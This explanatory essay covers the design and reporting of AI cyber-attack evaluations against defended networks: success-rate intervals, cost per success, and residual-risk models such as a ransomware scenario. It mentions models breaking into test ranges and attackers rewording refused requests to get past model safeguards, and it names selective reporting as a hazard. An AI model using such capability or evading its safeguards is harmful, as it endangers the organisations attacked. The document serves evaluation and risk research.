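Agent software has its own row because it can matter as much as the model. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that other models then matched Mythos when given a cheap harness (the software around a model). A table that listed only the models would have shown Mythos's advantage without showing that inexpensive software could give other models the same advantage.

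A report needs a row for setup errors because the other rows can't show whether a condition was intentional. OpenAI described two outside evaluations in which its models had internet access. AISI allowed this on purpose, so that agents could find their own tools as a real attacker would. Irregular meant to isolate its tests but misconfigured the environment. Both evaluators would enter "internet access: on", and only the row for setup errors would show that Irregular hadn't intended it.

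### Changing one defence at a time

A tester can measure what a defence does by repeating the same attack with only that defence changed. *COHORT* (2026) applies this idea to emulated company networks by changing the network's configuration and replaying an earlier attack, such as data theft or ransomware. The change is meant to reduce the attacker's progress while letting legitimate work continue.

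COHORT's attackers follow scripts, which keeps the attack the same in every run. But a scripted attacker won't look for a way around the new defence, so the test may overstate how well the defence would work against an adaptive attacker. An AI agent can look for another route, but its behaviour may also vary randomly between runs, so the tester needs many more runs.

Five defensive components that are either on or off can be combined in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A smaller design tests six levels of defence, one with every component on and five with a single component off. However, this design can miss overlap between components that block the same attacks, because when one is off, the others still block them.

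| | Network undivided | Network divided into zones |
|---|---|---|
| **Multi-factor authentication off** | 80% | 20% |
| **Multi-factor authentication on** | 20% | 15% |

Either defence alone cuts the attacker's success rate by 60 percentage points, from 80% to 20%. With both on, the rate is 15%, and removing either one raises it by only 5 points because the other still stops most attacks. A tester who only removed defences one at a time might conclude that neither was worth keeping, even though removing both would raise the rate to 80%. The tester should therefore also test the target with all defences off, and remove together any defences that might stop the same attack.

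Some components can't be tested alone. A response team, for example, can't act on an attack that hasn't been detected, so the tester can compare detection alone with detection and response together.

The budget should also be the same at every defence level. In its April tests, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run on its two easier grades of capture-the-flag task and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. This makes sense if the aim is to find out what a model can do, but the difference in scores between the grades then doesn't reflect difficulty alone. Evaluators will be tempted to do the same with hardened targets, because attacks on them take longer. It would be better to set one limit high enough for the hardest level and record how many runs had succeeded at several points below it.

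It is less obvious whether the attacking agent should stay fixed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, addresses a similar problem in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to score every model's output in the same way, but to let prompts and settings vary if they want to know the best a model can do. For graded results, using the same agent throughout gives the cleanest measure of the defence's effect. Adapting the agent to each level gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve. Reporting both shows how much of the defence's benefit depends on the attacker not adapting.

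Testers who adapt the agent shouldn't practise on the tasks they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's items for practice and keeping the rest for the final test. An evaluator with a single cyber range can't divide it like this and would need to build a variant for practice.

Even a careful design can produce results that aren't comparable across levels. A setup error may affect only one level, the developer may update the model between tests, or the defended network may keep too few of its services running. In these cases, the evaluator should publish both results but not subtract one from the other.

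### How much a few runs can show

Evaluators often have only ten or twelve runs at each level, so they should publish a confidence interval with every success rate. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval works for small numbers of runs, including when every run succeeds or every run fails. If evaluators calculated 95% intervals this way for many experiments, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

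For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end of the interval is the success rate *p* at which all 12 runs would succeed 2.5% of the time. Solving *p*¹² = 0.025 gives about 74%. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end is the rate at which three or more runs would succeed 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would.

| Result | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
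| 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| 11 of 12 | 62% to 99.8% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 0 of 12 | 0% to 26% |
| Not tested | None |

The second and third rows show the effect of excluding GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run on Zero Energy. Counting that run as a failure lowers the lower end of the interval by about ten points. The exclusion seems reasonable here, but evaluators should decide in advance which faults justify excluding a run. Otherwise they may look harder for faults in the runs whose results they dislike.

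Evaluators have to state whether an upper limit is one-sided or two-sided. For a result of 0 of 12, the two-sided 95% limit is 26%, but some evaluators give a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% at the upper end and is 22%.

Comparing two levels takes more runs than most evaluators expect. Suppose a model succeeds in 9 of 12 runs with a protection off and 5 of 12 with it on. Even if the protection did nothing, a difference at least this big would occur about 21% of the time (Fisher's exact test). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in the success rate from 75% to 42%, the tester would need about 40 runs at each level.

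These intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same target. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may conflate different notions of performance. How often a model breaks into Zero Energy differs from how often it would break into similar networks. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 120 out of 120 runs, the lower end of the interval for Zero Energy would rise to 97%, but we would know little more about other networks. One run on each of 12 different networks would be better evidence of how the model performs on similar networks.

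### Untested levels

A table of success rates should mark untested levels of defence as "not tested", because readers can easily mistake an empty cell for 0%. A result of 0 of 12 is evidence against a success rate above about 26%, while an untested level could have any success rate from 0% to 100%. Zero Energy had no security team, so the entry for GPT-6.2 Astra against an actively defended version should be "not tested".

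Treating missing results as zeros also distorts averages. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on an undefended target and 20% on a hardened one, and nobody has tested it against active defence. Entering a zero for the third level gives an average of 27%, compared with 40% for the two tested levels. Neither average is much use to a company with a security team, which needs the result for active defence.

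Evaluators sometimes skip the hardened level because a model has already failed at the undefended one. This may be a sensible way to save money, but the entry should then read, for example, "not tested; 0 of 12 undefended", so that readers can decide how far to trust the inference that the model would also fail at the hardened level. A result that the evaluator has but won't publish needs a different label, such as "withheld", because readers would otherwise assume that nobody had run the test.

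### Expected cost per success

A low success rate may not protect anyone if attempts are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, or equivalently the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate. At $5 an attempt and a success rate of 1%, a success costs $5 / 0.01 = $500 on average.

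In one of Irregular's challenges, which involved a misused encryption scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In another, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Successful runs in the second challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because a run stops when the model reaches the goal, while a failing run continues until it hits the limit. Reporting only that $7.15 would make the attack look more than a hundred times cheaper than it was.

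The expected cost is an average, and an unlucky attacker will spend more. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who spends $500 on 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of no success. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 299 attempts, or $1,495. If the attempts tend to fail for the same reason, as many prompt injections do, even 299 may not give a 95% chance.

The estimate is also very uncertain when successes are rare. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs behind the 1.7%, but one success in 60 runs would fit. The exact interval for 1 of 60 is 0.04% to 8.9%, which puts the cost per success between $43 and about $9,000.

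If no attempt succeeds, the evaluator can't calculate a cost per success but should still report the total spending. As Irregular points out, a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one that the tester abandoned after $2. The interval for the success rate also gives a rough lower limit on the cost per success. After 12 failures at $100 each, the success rate is probably no higher than 26%, so the cost per success is probably at least $380.

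This measure makes defence levels easy to compare. If hardening cuts the success rate from 50% to 1% and an attempt still costs $5, the attacker's expected cost rises from $10 to $500. It will often rise further, because attempts on a hardened target tend to take longer. Prices change quickly, so the report should give token counts as well as dollars.

Cost per success is least informative when defenders are active. It assumes the attacker can keep trying, but a failed attempt may alert the security team, which then closes the route or watches it more closely. Irregular accepts that the chance of succeeding within a few attempts may then matter more than cost. A report on an actively defended target should therefore also give the share of attacks that succeeded before the defenders contained them.

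### What current guidance covers

Guidance on AI evaluations covers the model in much more detail than the target. The Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider that runs it and the number of trials, and to state and justify whether safeguards were on. It also asks for full logs and a measure of uncertainty. It recommends reporting any signs that the model recognised the test, which would be useful to add to the table above.

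But the Network's guidance excludes tests of safeguards and of AI agents, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. A cyber-range evaluation tests an agent, and a prompt-injection evaluation often tests safeguards. The guidance has no field for the defences protecting the target, which is understandable for a document mainly about question sets.

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary practices, with a section on analysing and reporting results. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, including those for agents. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* presented a four-stage method for designing assessments of almost any AI system. An evaluator could use it to plan a test across several defence levels, but would still have to decide which details of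 the defences to record.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, comes closer to addressing the problem. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to state the assumptions in their threat models, including the tools and skills an attack requires, how capable the attackers are and which vulnerabilities are in scope. The Forum also notes that several companies' risk thresholds refer to "hardened" or "patched" targets, but that there is little agreement on best practice in security.

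Meta's threshold, one of the more specific, covers a model that can take over a corporate-scale network protected by best practices such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. Those examples would fill two of the five defence rows in the table, but they don't cover whether anyone is monitoring the network, so two evaluators could apply the same threshold to very different targets.

### Expense, secrecy and selective reporting

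Critics of graded reporting can argue that an evaluator would soon run out of staff if it needed a new range for every defence level. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and the first Astra model it tested there solved it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," as Engadget reported.

However, most of the expense is in building the first version. Evaluators can create several levels from one range by switching protections on and off, and the runs are fairly cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, the 80 runs needed to compare two levels properly would cost about $13,400. AISI already plans to reuse Zero Energy in a modified form. Even when the best model always solves a range, evaluators can still use it to measure how much time and money each added protection adds to an attack.

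Smaller evaluators may not be able to afford even this. The Network leaves open which practices they should prioritise when money is short. For graded results, two levels with enough runs would usually be more useful than six levels with two runs each. The two levels could be an undefended target and the level closest to the systems the evaluator is most concerned about.

Publishing more detail could also help attackers. Irregular left out technical details of the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found, because some may still exist in systems that people use. Publishing exact alert settings would also be risky. If a company reveals that its software raises an alarm after ten failed logins, an attacker will stop at nine. Published solutions can also end up in training data.

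A report can still include the table, which doesn't need product names, alert settings or the route the attacker took. An attacker would learn very little about a simulated network from "Multi-factor authentication on, nobody monitoring". The risk is greater for a test on a real company's systems, where criminals would learn from the same line when to attack. In that case, the evaluator could give the full configuration to a government agency or another trusted tester and publish only the categories of defence, perhaps after the company has fixed the weaknesses.

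Selective reporting is harder to prevent. A developer that wants its model to look safe can test it against an unusually strong target, while a company selling an AI hacking tool can choose a weak one. The choice of target may also affect how a company rates a model under its own rules. OpenAI, for example, makes success against hardened targets part of its Critical threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid such a rating could argue that the targets its model broke into weren't hardened.

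Even honestly run tests can mislead if the developer publishes only some of the results. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% at each of five defence levels, and the developer runs 12 attempts at each. There is about a 32% chance that the model will succeed three times or fewer at one or more levels. The developer could then publish only the result from one such level, a success rate of 25% or less.

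Preregistration would make this harder. The Network describes preregistration as agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before the evaluator starts work with the model. For graded results, the evaluator would list the defence levels and the number of runs in advance, then report every listed level, including any it did not test. Preregistration doesn't stop a developer from choosing easy or hard levels. An outside evaluator could reduce that problem by requiring at least one standard level in every report, so that every developer's model is tested on the same target.

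## Estimating residual risk from graded results

Success rates at several defence levels show where a model can do damage, but insurers and governments also want to know how much harm to expect. Inherent risk is the harm expected if the targets had no defences, and residual risk is the harm expected given the defences they have. Both are long-run averages, so a guaranteed loss of £100,000 a year counts the same as a 10% yearly chance of losing £1m.

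Nobody can observe inherent risk directly. If every organisation switched off its defences, many more people would attack, and the old attack figures would no longer apply. Inherent risk is mainly useful for comparison, because the gap between it and residual risk gives a rough estimate of how much the defences reduce risk.

### Adding up the defence levels

The simplest estimate of residual risk treats each defence level separately and adds up the results:

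*R* = Σ *N*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ

For defence level *i*, *N*ᵢ is the number of targets, *a*ᵢ is the number of attacks on each target per year, *s*ᵢ is the attack success rate, and *L*ᵢ is the average loss from a successful attack.

In this invented example, attackers with a new AI model try to break into each of 1,000 organisations once every five years on average. Nobody has tested the model against active defence, so we have to guess its success rate there, at 1% to 10%.

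| Level | Organisations | Attacks a year | Success rate | Break-ins a year | Loss per break-in | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended | 500 | 100 | 60% | 60 | £1m | £60m |
| Hardened | 400 | 80 | 20% | 16 | £2m | £32m |
| Actively defended | 100 | 20 | 1–10% (untested) | 0.2–2 | £5m | £1m–£10m |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | | 76–78 | | £93m–£102m |

An analyst with only the undefended result might apply the 60% to every organisation. That would give 120 break-ins a year and a loss of £216m, which is roughly the inherent risk. On these figures, the defences prevent a little over half of the expected loss.

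The untested level hardly matters here, because the guess can change the total by only £9m. But if the actively defended organisations were power companies and large hospitals, and a break-in at one of them cost £100m, the total would be between £112m and £292m. All of that uncertainty would come from a tenth of the organisations and at most two of the year's 78 break-ins.

The average also doesn't show how much losses would vary from year to year. At a 1% success rate, attackers would break into one of the actively defended organisations about once every five years. Losses would be about £92m in most years and £192m or more in an occasional year.

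### Which term an evaluation supplies

A security evaluation supplies only the success rate, and only for the model, budget and starting position tested. Lukošiūtė and Swanda make a similar point using the three usual parts of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating its frequency and estimating its consequences. Choosing a capability to test identifies the hazard, and running the test gives part of the frequency. The rest depends on whether attackers adopt the tool. They are more likely to adopt it if it saves money, lets them attack many victims at once, needs little skill or helps them evade defences.

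Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied this to AI assistants that answer attackers' technical questions. The models usually complied and were moderately accurate, but the researchers rated the risk as only moderate because the answers gave attackers few practical advantages. Those models are long out of date, but even a perfectly accurate assistant would not make the risk high if attackers gained little from using it.

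The other terms have to come from other sources. Finding the number of targets at each level requires a survey of organisations' defences, like the Australian government's reporting on how many federal entities reach Maturity Level Two. Attack counts can come from incident reports. Losses can come from insurers or surveys of victims, and the effect of backups belongs in this term rather than in the success rate.

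The attack count and the success rate must also refer to the same event. On Zero Energy, the models could reach internal services from the start, so the matching count is the number of intruders who gain that same reach. Multiplying the models' success rate by the number of phishing emails a company receives would give a total that is far too high.

The terms also depend on each other. If a new model makes an attack cheaper, more people may try it, and last year's attack count would then be too low even if the success rate is right.

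### The cyber risk models of December 2025

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated all of these terms for nine kinds of attack. They counted from the attackers' side, multiplying the number of attacking groups by the attempts per group, the chance of success and the damage per success. The first two terms give the total number of attacks, as *N* × *a* does in the sum above. Their method has six steps:

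1. Choose scenarios, each with one type of attacker, target and method. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized firm through a web application, then steals and encrypts its data.
2. Divide each attack into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. Estimate every term for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose benchmarks to represent AI capability. The researchers used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
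5. Ask experts how each term would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task.
6. Draw random values from the experts' ranges, multiply them, and repeat this many times to get a distribution of yearly losses.

Each number in the ransomware scenario involves a lot of judgement. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, the people and groups who carry out attacks using ransomware supplied by other criminals. They estimated that 200 of these were groups of about ten, and that 80 of those groups attacked firms of the right size. Of the 80, they estimated that 32 both stole and encrypted data, and that about 10 of the 32 got in through web applications. Their range for that last figure was 1 to 40.

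Published counts were little help in estimating the number of attempts. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people the researchers thought were involved. Such counts may well include every scan or phishing email. Murray and colleagues settled on 200 attempts a year per group, based mainly on how much staff time an attack takes.

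An attempt has to get through nine stages that can fail. The researchers put the chance of getting in at 60%, of then running malicious code at 50%, of then gaining higher privileges at 70%, and so on. The product of all nine is 6.4%. Each probability assumes that the previous stage succeeded, which reduces the problem of treating correlated layers as independent. The average damage is about $0.8m, mostly recovery costs, so the expected loss without AI is

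10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8m ≈ $102m a year.

With the AI available in late 2025, 90% of the simulated results fell between $8.8m and $1.75bn, a factor of about 200. With an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30m to $2.9bn. Models have since come closer to solving every task, at least on Cybench.

#### How the models treat defences

Murray and colleagues fixed the target's defences in each scenario. The small firm is mostly at level MIL1 of a US Department of Energy maturity model, which here means it does the basics well. When estimating each stage, the researchers considered what defences such a firm would typically have. For example, they cite rates of multi-factor authentication use of 34% at medium-sized companies and 87% at large ones.

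Hardening therefore affects the result through the stage probabilities, but active defence has no term of its own. The researchers didn't include a separate stage for evasion because they had already allowed for it in the others. They also didn't model defenders improving their security in response to AI, because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster.

A second ransomware scenario involves a large firm with better defences, but comparing the two scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of defence, because the firm's size and the ransom also differ.

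#### How the models use experts

Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in the small-firm ransomware scenario. For each term, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons as a group and revised their estimates. One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert per round, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists.

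For the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

The simulated experts' estimates also, oddly, gave a lower expected loss when attackers had the AI of 2025 in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder the attackers. But the simulated experts' ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, and this lowered the average by excluding rare, very large losses. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI made these attackers less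 dangerous.

A deeper weakness is that the experts had to estimate how a benchmark score relates to success against a defended firm, because nobody had measured it. Graded results could replace some of that judgement. For example, a tester could build a network with a typical small firm's defences, run the AI model against it, and record how often the model gets through each of the nine stages.

### When attackers move to weaker targets

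The invented example assumes that attackers ignore defences when they choose a target. If half of the attacks on hardened and actively defended organisations moved to weakly defended ones instead, the weakly defended group would face 150 attacks a year, up from 100. Total break-ins would rise to 98 or 99, and the expected loss would rise from £93m–£102m to about £107m–£111m.

However, if a break-in at an actively defended organisation costs £100m, displacement changes the range from £112m–£292m to £116m–£206m. There are more break-ins, but the worst-case loss is lower because fewer attackers try the organisations where a break-in costs the most.

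Displacement can also cancel the benefit of hardening. Suppose that 200 of the 500 weakly defended organisations harden their systems. If attackers carry on as before, there will be 16 fewer break-ins a year. But if the 40 attacks that would have hit those organisations go to the other 300, the total won't fall. The 200 organisations are safer, while the expected number of break-ins at each of the 300 rises from 0.12 to 0.2 a year. Each newly hardened organisation could truthfully report a lower residual risk even though the country's was unchanged.

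Murray and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this could happen with ransomware. They found that vulnerable small firms were plentiful, and estimated that staff time limits a ten-person group to about 150 attacks a year. If that's right, a group that gives up on a hardened firm can spend the time attacking a different one. They also cite figures showing that the average ransomware victim had 231 employees in late 2023, 32% fewer than in the previous quarter. According to one of their sources, medium-sized firms appeal to gangs partly because they spend less on security. But such firms may be attractive for other reasons, and gangs had favoured large companies only a few months earlier.

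AI could also shift attackers toward well-defended targets by bringing those targets within their reach. Murray and colleagues looked for this shift by pairing scenarios with small and large targets, and found no clear sign of it for ransomware. For attacks on infrastructure, the estimated number of groups attacking large facilities grew more than the number attacking small ones, but these estimates came from simulated experts.

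### Safeguards on the attacking model

The success rates in the example are for an AI model without safeguards, but a real attacker may first have to get past refusals and filters. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the model's capabilities. They left this factor out of their own estimates because determined attackers could get around most safeguards in 2025.

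The factor should apply only to the risk that the model adds, since an attacker who can't use it may still attack by hand or with a weaker model. If *g* is the probability of access, *s*₁ the success rate with the model and *s*₀ the rate without it, the overall success rate is

*g* × *s*₁ + (1 − *g*) × *s*₀.

In the invented example, suppose that attackers without the model succeed 30% of the time against weakly defended organisations and 5% of the time against hardened ones. If safeguards reduce *g* to 10%, the success rates are 33% and 6.5%, which gives about 38 break-ins a year at these two levels, compared with 76 with full access and 34 with no access. Multiplying 76 by 10% would give fewer than 8, far below the 34 that would happen without the model.

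Tests of safeguards don't measure *g* directly. An attacker can reword a refused request and try again, so the chance of eventually getting an answer may be much higher than the share of requests the model answers in a test. But a whole attack may need hundreds of answers. For an open-weight model, *g* is close to 1, since users can usually remove the safeguards.

The value of *g* probably differs between attackers too. Someone skilled enough to attack a hardened network may also be good at getting around filters. Safeguards would then protect weakly defended organisations from amateurs more than they protect hardened ones from professionals, and the analyst would need a separate *g* for each level of defence.

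### Defences in a Bayesian network

A single formula becomes hard to follow as an analyst adds displacement, safeguards and defenders' responses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for handling the connections between such factors. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable with several possible states, and arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. Murray and colleagues also used one for their calculations, but theirs mostly links benchmark scores to the stages of a fixed attack.

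To build a network, researchers start with a threshold, such as AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope. They break it down into measurable variables, decide which variables affect which, and set starting probabilities using test results, incident data and expert opinion. Software then calculates the probability of crossing the threshold. When researchers enter new evidence, the software updates the other probabilities.

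Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing whose outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Its variables include the AI's command of language on the attacker's side and email filtering on the defender's. The sketch is illustrative and does not estimate real risk, but a smaller version with invented numbers shows how the method works. Each cell is the chance that an employee opens the email.

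| | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary email** | 5% | 1% |
| **Expert-quality email** | 20% | 4% |

Suppose that half of phishing emails are expert-quality, that 60% of companies have strong filters, and that the two are unrelated. The overall chance that an employee opens a phishing email is then 6.5%. If a new evaluation shows that AI now lets every attacker write expert-quality emails, the chance rises to 10.4%. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. Under the original assumptions, if we know only that an employee opened the email, the probability that the company had a weak filter rises from 40% to 77%.

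An analyst can therefore change the defences, whereas Murray and colleagues fixed them for each scenario. Graded results would fit into a table like this one, with a column for each defence level. An evaluator who had tested two levels could enter the measured success rates and ask experts only about the third. Jackson and colleagues suggest other measures of defence, including the time needed to contain an attack and how likely organisations are to apply a defence properly.

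They also describe a way to combine expert opinion with data by counting an expert's estimate as a number of observations, with more for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert thinks that 20% of employees would open an email, and the researchers count this as 10 observations. If 9 of 90 employees open it in a trial, the new estimate is (2 + 9) / (10 + 90) = 11%. With enough data, the expert's opinion has little effect on the estimate.

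Confidence may be a poor basis for the weights, though. Murray and colleagues compared the width of each expert's range with the distance between that expert's best guess and the group's average. Experts who allow for disagreement should give wider ranges when their best guess is further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts did this and others hardly did.

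Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into the probabilities that a network needs. Researchers also have to keep revising the network's structure as attackers and defenders change, and some of the available data come from companies that sell security products and may exaggerate the threat. Researchers can't use even a well-maintained network to determine how much risk is acceptable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

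### Risk after mitigation in company and EU rules

Companies' frameworks rarely require a figure for residual risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test a model's cyber capabilities before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. Comparing the first two tests shows how much the safeguards reduce the help a user can get, but not how much harm the remaining help would cause, which also depends on the targets' defences.

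Most frameworks set capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold, and require extra safeguards when a model reaches one. The company must then judge whether those safeguards are sufficient. The Forum accepts that risk thresholds would measure the danger more directly, but considers them hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain.

Governments took a similar approach at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They aimed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", which describes inherent risk.

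Some frameworks include part of what is needed to calculate an expected loss. In their review, Jackson and colleagues found that Google DeepMind refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. Magic, an AI coding company, uses a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and xAI defines a catastrophic event as one causing more than 100 deaths or $1bn in damage. But cyber thresholds generally didn't include probabilities, so they couldn't be used for this calculation.

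Jackson and colleagues also criticise the common practice of judging a new model by how much risk it adds beyond existing models. If five models in a row each raise the total risk by 10%, each increase may look tolerable, but together they raise the total by 61%. An estimate of total residual risk would show this increase.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is closer to a residual-risk rule. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of serious harms, set criteria for acceptable risk, and apply those criteria with a safety margin before going ahead with a model. But the estimates can be qualitative, so a company doesn't have to produce a sum like the one above.

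### False precision

A critic can object that multiplying several guesses gives a number that looks like a measurement. Somebody may quote the $102m from the ransomware scenario without mentioning that the number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 40. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

An official who rates a risk as "high" without giving numbers has still made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, but nobody else can check them. Publishing a range for each term in the estimate lets other people challenge it and shows which measurement would reduce the uncertainty most.

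The next table does this for the invented example. It starts from a 5% success rate against active defence, which gives a total of £97m if a break-in at that level costs £5m and £192m if it costs £100m. Each row then changes only one input.

| Input | Range | Total if the loss is £5m | Total if the loss is £100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per organisation per year | 0.15–0.25 | £73m–£121m | £144m–£240m |
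| Success rate, hardened | 15–25% | £89m–£105m | £184m–£200m |
| Success rate, actively defended | 1–10% | £93m–£102m | £112m–£292m |

The first step should be to find out whether the loss is closer to £5m or £100m, because this determines which further evidence would be most useful. Testing the model against active defence would be most useful if the loss is £100m, whereas at £5m it would hardly change the estimate and better attack counts would help most.

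The test would also need to be fairly large, because bringing the upper 95% limit below 10%, the top of the original guess, would take 36 failures in a row.

In real estimates, the uncertainty may be spread more evenly across the inputs. Murray and colleagues found that their four main terms contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so better estimates of success rates alone would still have left a wide range. This kind of analysis also covers only the inputs included in the estimate. The table above, for example, leaves out displacement because the sum behind it assumes that attackers don't move.

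Another check is to compare a model's total with actual losses. Murray and colleagues scaled up their ransomware scenario to cover all affiliates and got about $600m a year in ransom payments, compared with a published figure of $813m for 2024. That is fairly close for such a rough calculation, but the errors may have cancelled out. If the true number of groups were half their estimate and the true success rate twice as high, the total would be the same.
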